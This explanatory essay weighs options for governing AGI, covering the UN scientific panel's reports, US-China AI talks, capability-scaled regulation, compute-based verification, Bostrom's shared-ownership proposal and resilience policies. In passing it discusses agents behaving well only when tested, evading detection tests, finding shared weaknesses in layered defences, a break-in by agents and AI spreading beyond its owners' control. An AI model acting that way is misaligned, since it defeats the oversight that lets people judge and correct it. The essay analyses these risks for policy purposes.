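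The panel's report contains no recommendations. In the *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, a reporter asked why the panel had not called for an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that policy recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa called the report the minimum that all 40 members could accept.

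Two months earlier, Bengio had been pessimistic about what that minimum would include. In the slides for the UN group, Glenn quotes him regretting that the scientific panel had no working group on AGI. Bengio said most members worried much more about present harms and inequality, and some resisted describing loss of control as a plausible consequence of AI deception. They included ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry. In July, however, one of Ressa's three headlines was that control is not guaranteed.

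By September the panel had gone further, devoting its first thematic brief to the Hugging Face break-in and the risk of losing human control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports the panel's main conclusions, which are that stopping this incident does not show that people can reliably control more capable agents, and that the problem for governments is shifting from models to agents. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring. Its members could agree on this without defining AGI because they were discussing what agents had already done.

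Governments were supposed to discuss the July report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva a few days after the report was released. António Guterres, the UN's secretary-general, asked for common baselines for frontier systems and shared methods of verifying risks, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. His other priorities were human rights, help for poorer countries and transparency about AI's environmental effects. He did not propose separate rules for AGI. The dialogue covers only civilian AI. Governments will meet again in New York in 2027.

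The United States and China have started talks on AI. They agreed to the talks in May, at a summit in Beijing, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. In September the White House announced them as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", along with a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. A ban on superintelligence in that sense would cover all AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and the Chinese one calls the same talks an "AI Dialogue".

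The talks have produced a plan for the two sides to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel is less developed. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the White House has not defined what counts as an incident, and public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

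When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Their clearest agreement, as described by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, was that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This rule restricts autonomy in one kind of work, so it can be applied without deciding whether a system is AGI. Its scope is still unclear, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions" in the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone choosing a single target might count as the first but not the second. Neither side has explained how the agreement will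 work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

A treaty of the kind Glenn wants looks unlikely under the present US administration. Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science policy, has said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

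### One scale or a separate regime?

Governments could instead regulate all AI on a single scale of capability. Developers of weak models would have few duties or none. As models became more capable, developers would have to publish reports, then admit outside testers, then get permission before release. Regulators would accept the same kind of evidence at every level. Under a separate regime, a system that crossed some line would face a different sort of rule, such as a ban or a demand for a new kind of evidence.

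Which is better depends on whether capabilities arrive gradually, and on whether evidence that weaker systems are safe still holds for stronger ones.

| | Safety evidence carries over | Safety evidence does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities arrive gradually | One scale | One scale with a separate regime at the top |
| Capabilities arrive suddenly | One scale plus emergency powers | A separate ban, already in force |

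If progress is gradual and evidence from earlier models applies to later ones, a single scale of requirements that rise with capability is clearly better than a special law for AGI. Inspectors who had examined ten generations of models would know what to look for in the eleventh and could require a little more of its developer. A special law would mainly add disputes about whether the eleventh model counted as AGI.

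Gradual progress would let regulators see more capable agents coming, but it helps less if the tests that worked on earlier agents become unreliable. The scale would then need a point beyond which passing a test no longer counted. Before building a system beyond that point, a developer would need evidence that a model could not fake by behaving well. The ban on long-term planning agents fits this approach, because its supporters expect testing to fail for those agents. Regulators would also have time to watch for early signs that tests were failing, such as the difference in sensitivity to testing between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and could set the cutoff well below the dangerous level.

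Capabilities might also jump while the safety methods still worked, for example if somebody published a harness that made an existing model far more capable overnight. The right precautions would be the same as for any model of that ability, but nobody would have taken them yet. A separate law for AGI would not help much. Regulators would need the power to suspend the model within days while they tested it, and a way to warn other countries. OpenAI's preference for executive agencies makes most sense in this case, since an agency can act faster than a legislature.

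In the remaining case, the one Byrnes fears, a new kind of AI becomes superintelligent soon after it first looks impressive, and little of what people learned from language models applies to it. It could rise from the bottom of the scale to the top before its first inspection, so only a ban already in force might stop it. But if Byrnes is also right that the system could run on a gaming card, inspectors would probably never find it. A separate ban is most justified in this case, but also most likely to fail. It would work better against a sudden advance that needed a large data centre, because Aguirre's chips could restrict what the data centre runs.

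Nobody knows yet which case is true, so a rule should work in as many of them as possible. The best candidate is a single scale with emergency powers and a ban at the top, which developers could escape only with evidence that does not depend on good behaviour. It would handle three of the four cases. In the fourth, a treaty devoted to AGI might do slightly better if it covered small experiments, but it would have to intrude on a great many harmless ones. Supporters of a separate regime could fairly say that the top of this scale is one, though the word "AGI" would not trigger it.

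### Can a law define what it forbids?

Opponents of special rules often point out that researchers have no agreed definition of AGI. This is a serious problem for Glenn's panel, whose definition could cover some present systems or none, depending on how a court read "a broad range of tasks". It is less serious for a law that names particular abilities. Participants in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) wanted governments to look for systems that can automate much of research and development, operate autonomously for long periods, or affect military outcomes. They thought definitions based on benchmarks were a poor guide to these risks.

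Glenn's slides include another list, which he attributes to the head of Microsoft AI. Under it, people would shut down a system that could do four things without human involvement: improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources, and act autonomously.

A rule that requires all four properties could easily miss systems it is meant to cover. Suppose each property has a separate test that detects it 80% of the time when it is present. All four tests would be positive for only 41% of systems with every property. A regulator could instead act on any single positive result, but if each test also gave a false alarm 10% of the time, this would wrongly stop 34% of systems with none of the properties. Acting on any two positive results would catch 97% of systems with all four properties and wrongly stop about 5% of those with none. These figures assume that the tests make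 mistakes independently, but a system that understood the tests' purpose might evade all of them.

A law therefore doesn't have to define AGI, but it still needs good measurements. The legislature must also be willing to update the law's list of properties, because the properties that matter in 2030 may differ from those people fear in 2026.

### Who could check?

A treaty also has to work when countries try to cheat, and the physical size of current AI makes cheating harder. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, training a model with 10²⁷ operations in three months would take about 130,000 chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. A country that hid only 1,000 chips would need 32 years to train the same model. Ressa said at the July briefing that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters, so a few governments could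 apply most of the controls.

None of this would help inspectors find the system Byrnes imagines, which someone could train on a few gaming graphics cards. Aguirre writes that the only known way to make powerful general AI is through massive computation, and his plan depends on that staying true.

Even without a new kind of AI, a fixed limit on computation would slowly stop working, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, and each lower limit would affect more companies and be harder to check.

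Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what a system is for. Two training runs of the same size might produce a language model that answers questions and a planner that tries to run a company for ten years. The two would differ in how the developer rewards the system, which is recorded in its code and training data. To enforce the ban that Bengio and colleagues propose, officials would probably have to inspect both the chips and those records inside the company. Rival governments would hesitate to show each other those records.

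Aguirre argues that countries might cooperate anyway if their leaders came to believe that AGI would take power away from whoever built it, because they would then see nothing to gain by cheating. That would make a treaty much easier to keep than one on nuclear weapons, which do give power to their owners. But leaders who weren't certain they could control AGI could still decide to cheat if they thought they had a better chance of controlling it than their rivals did.

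### Waiting for proof

LeCun would wait for a promising design before regulating it, while Glenn fears that AGI could spread across the internet before countries finish negotiating. The scientific panel describes the same difficulty more neutrally, saying that governments need evidence to make good rules but that clear evidence may come too late to act on.

Treaty negotiations are slow compared with AI progress. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports a UN panel's finding that the complexity of tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. If that pace continued through five years of negotiations, complexity would grow between 380-fold and 33,000-fold. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but it shows why a treaty that named a particular level of ability might be out of date by the time countries signed it.

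Several groups therefore want a general treaty with parts that governments can change separately. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* with protocols for the most urgent problems. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* favours one framework with annexes. An open letter described in Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* asks for a convention with one section on narrow AI and another on AGI. Splitting the convention this way would immediately raise the question of which section should cover agents.

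A country can also pass a rule now that takes effect only if a measurable event happens, such as an AI doing most of a company's research without supervision. Officials then will not have to write a law during an emergency if AGI is close, and the rule imposes almost no burden if AGI is far off. But companies would have years to learn how to avoid triggering it, so legislators would need to review the wording regularly.

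### Who would hold the power?

Restrictions on AGI could protect people from an AI but not from whoever controls it. A regulator that could switch off any model by withholding a licence might use that power against political opponents. Licences could also protect the few companies able to meet the conditions from competition. OpenAI's reliance on executive agencies has a similar weakness, because officials could make decisions about superintelligence without a public vote or a published standard.

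*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a way to spread some of this power. One or more companies would build AGI under government safety rules, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. A company's home government could still block a dangerous product, but would promise not to seize the company. Bostrom thinks rivals who own part of the first AGI might be less willing to race to build their own. He doubts that a UN-run project would be practical, because the governments and investors who now hold power would have little reason to fund it and international bodies are often slow.

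Bostrom compares his plan with a project owned by the US government using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction f of people share something equally and everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient is 1 − f. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American national project would score about 0.96, even if every American benefited equally. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide ownership of shares. His plan is therefore less unequal by this measure, but still extremely unequal. He concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence.

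Owning shares also does not guarantee control. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, some shares carry 1,000 votes each and ordinary shares carry one. If 1% of the shares were the first kind, their holders would have 91% of the votes. He says votes should ideally be widely distributed too, but founders have an obvious reason to resist. His plan could operate under either a single scale or a separate regime, since it mostly concerns who owns the companies and leaves the safety rules to governments.

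### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make society resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from whatever AI does, over policies that limit who can build or use it. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that limits on access are hard to enforce as powerful models get cheaper, and that they leave society dependent on a few companies that could fail or abuse their position. Limits may also deny defenders the tools they need. For example, a hospital without access to a restricted model cannot use it to find flaws in its own software, but a criminal with a stolen copy might.

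OpenAI agrees that resilience is essential whichever school of thought is right. It compares the task with making the internet safe, where the field of cybersecurity, including encryption, monitoring and emergency teams, reduced the danger to a level society could live with. No single law or company was responsible for that. Faster software repairs, laboratories that screen orders for dangerous DNA, and hospitals that can keep working when their computers fail would be worth having even if nobody ever built AGI, so these precautions would waste the least if concerns about AGI proved wrong.

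Resilience works best when people can survive the first failures and learn from them. In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which became safer through incident reports, independent scrutiny and layers of protection, but warns that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents. Suppose an attack has to get past three defences, each of which independently stops 90% of attacks, so that only one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If an agent could study all three and find a shared weakness in 5% of its attempts, at least one attempt in 20 would succeed, and a fourth defence with the same weakness would not stop those attacks.

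Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders will also have capable AI and will find many such weaknesses first. That is plausible for software, which people can test repeatedly and repair. It is much less plausible for a new virus, because vaccines take time to make and distribute, or for an agent that has spread beyond its owners' control. Restriction is easiest to justify for abilities like these, where one failure could be irreversible. For most other uses of AI, including many that would count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, resilience would do more good with fewer drawbacks.
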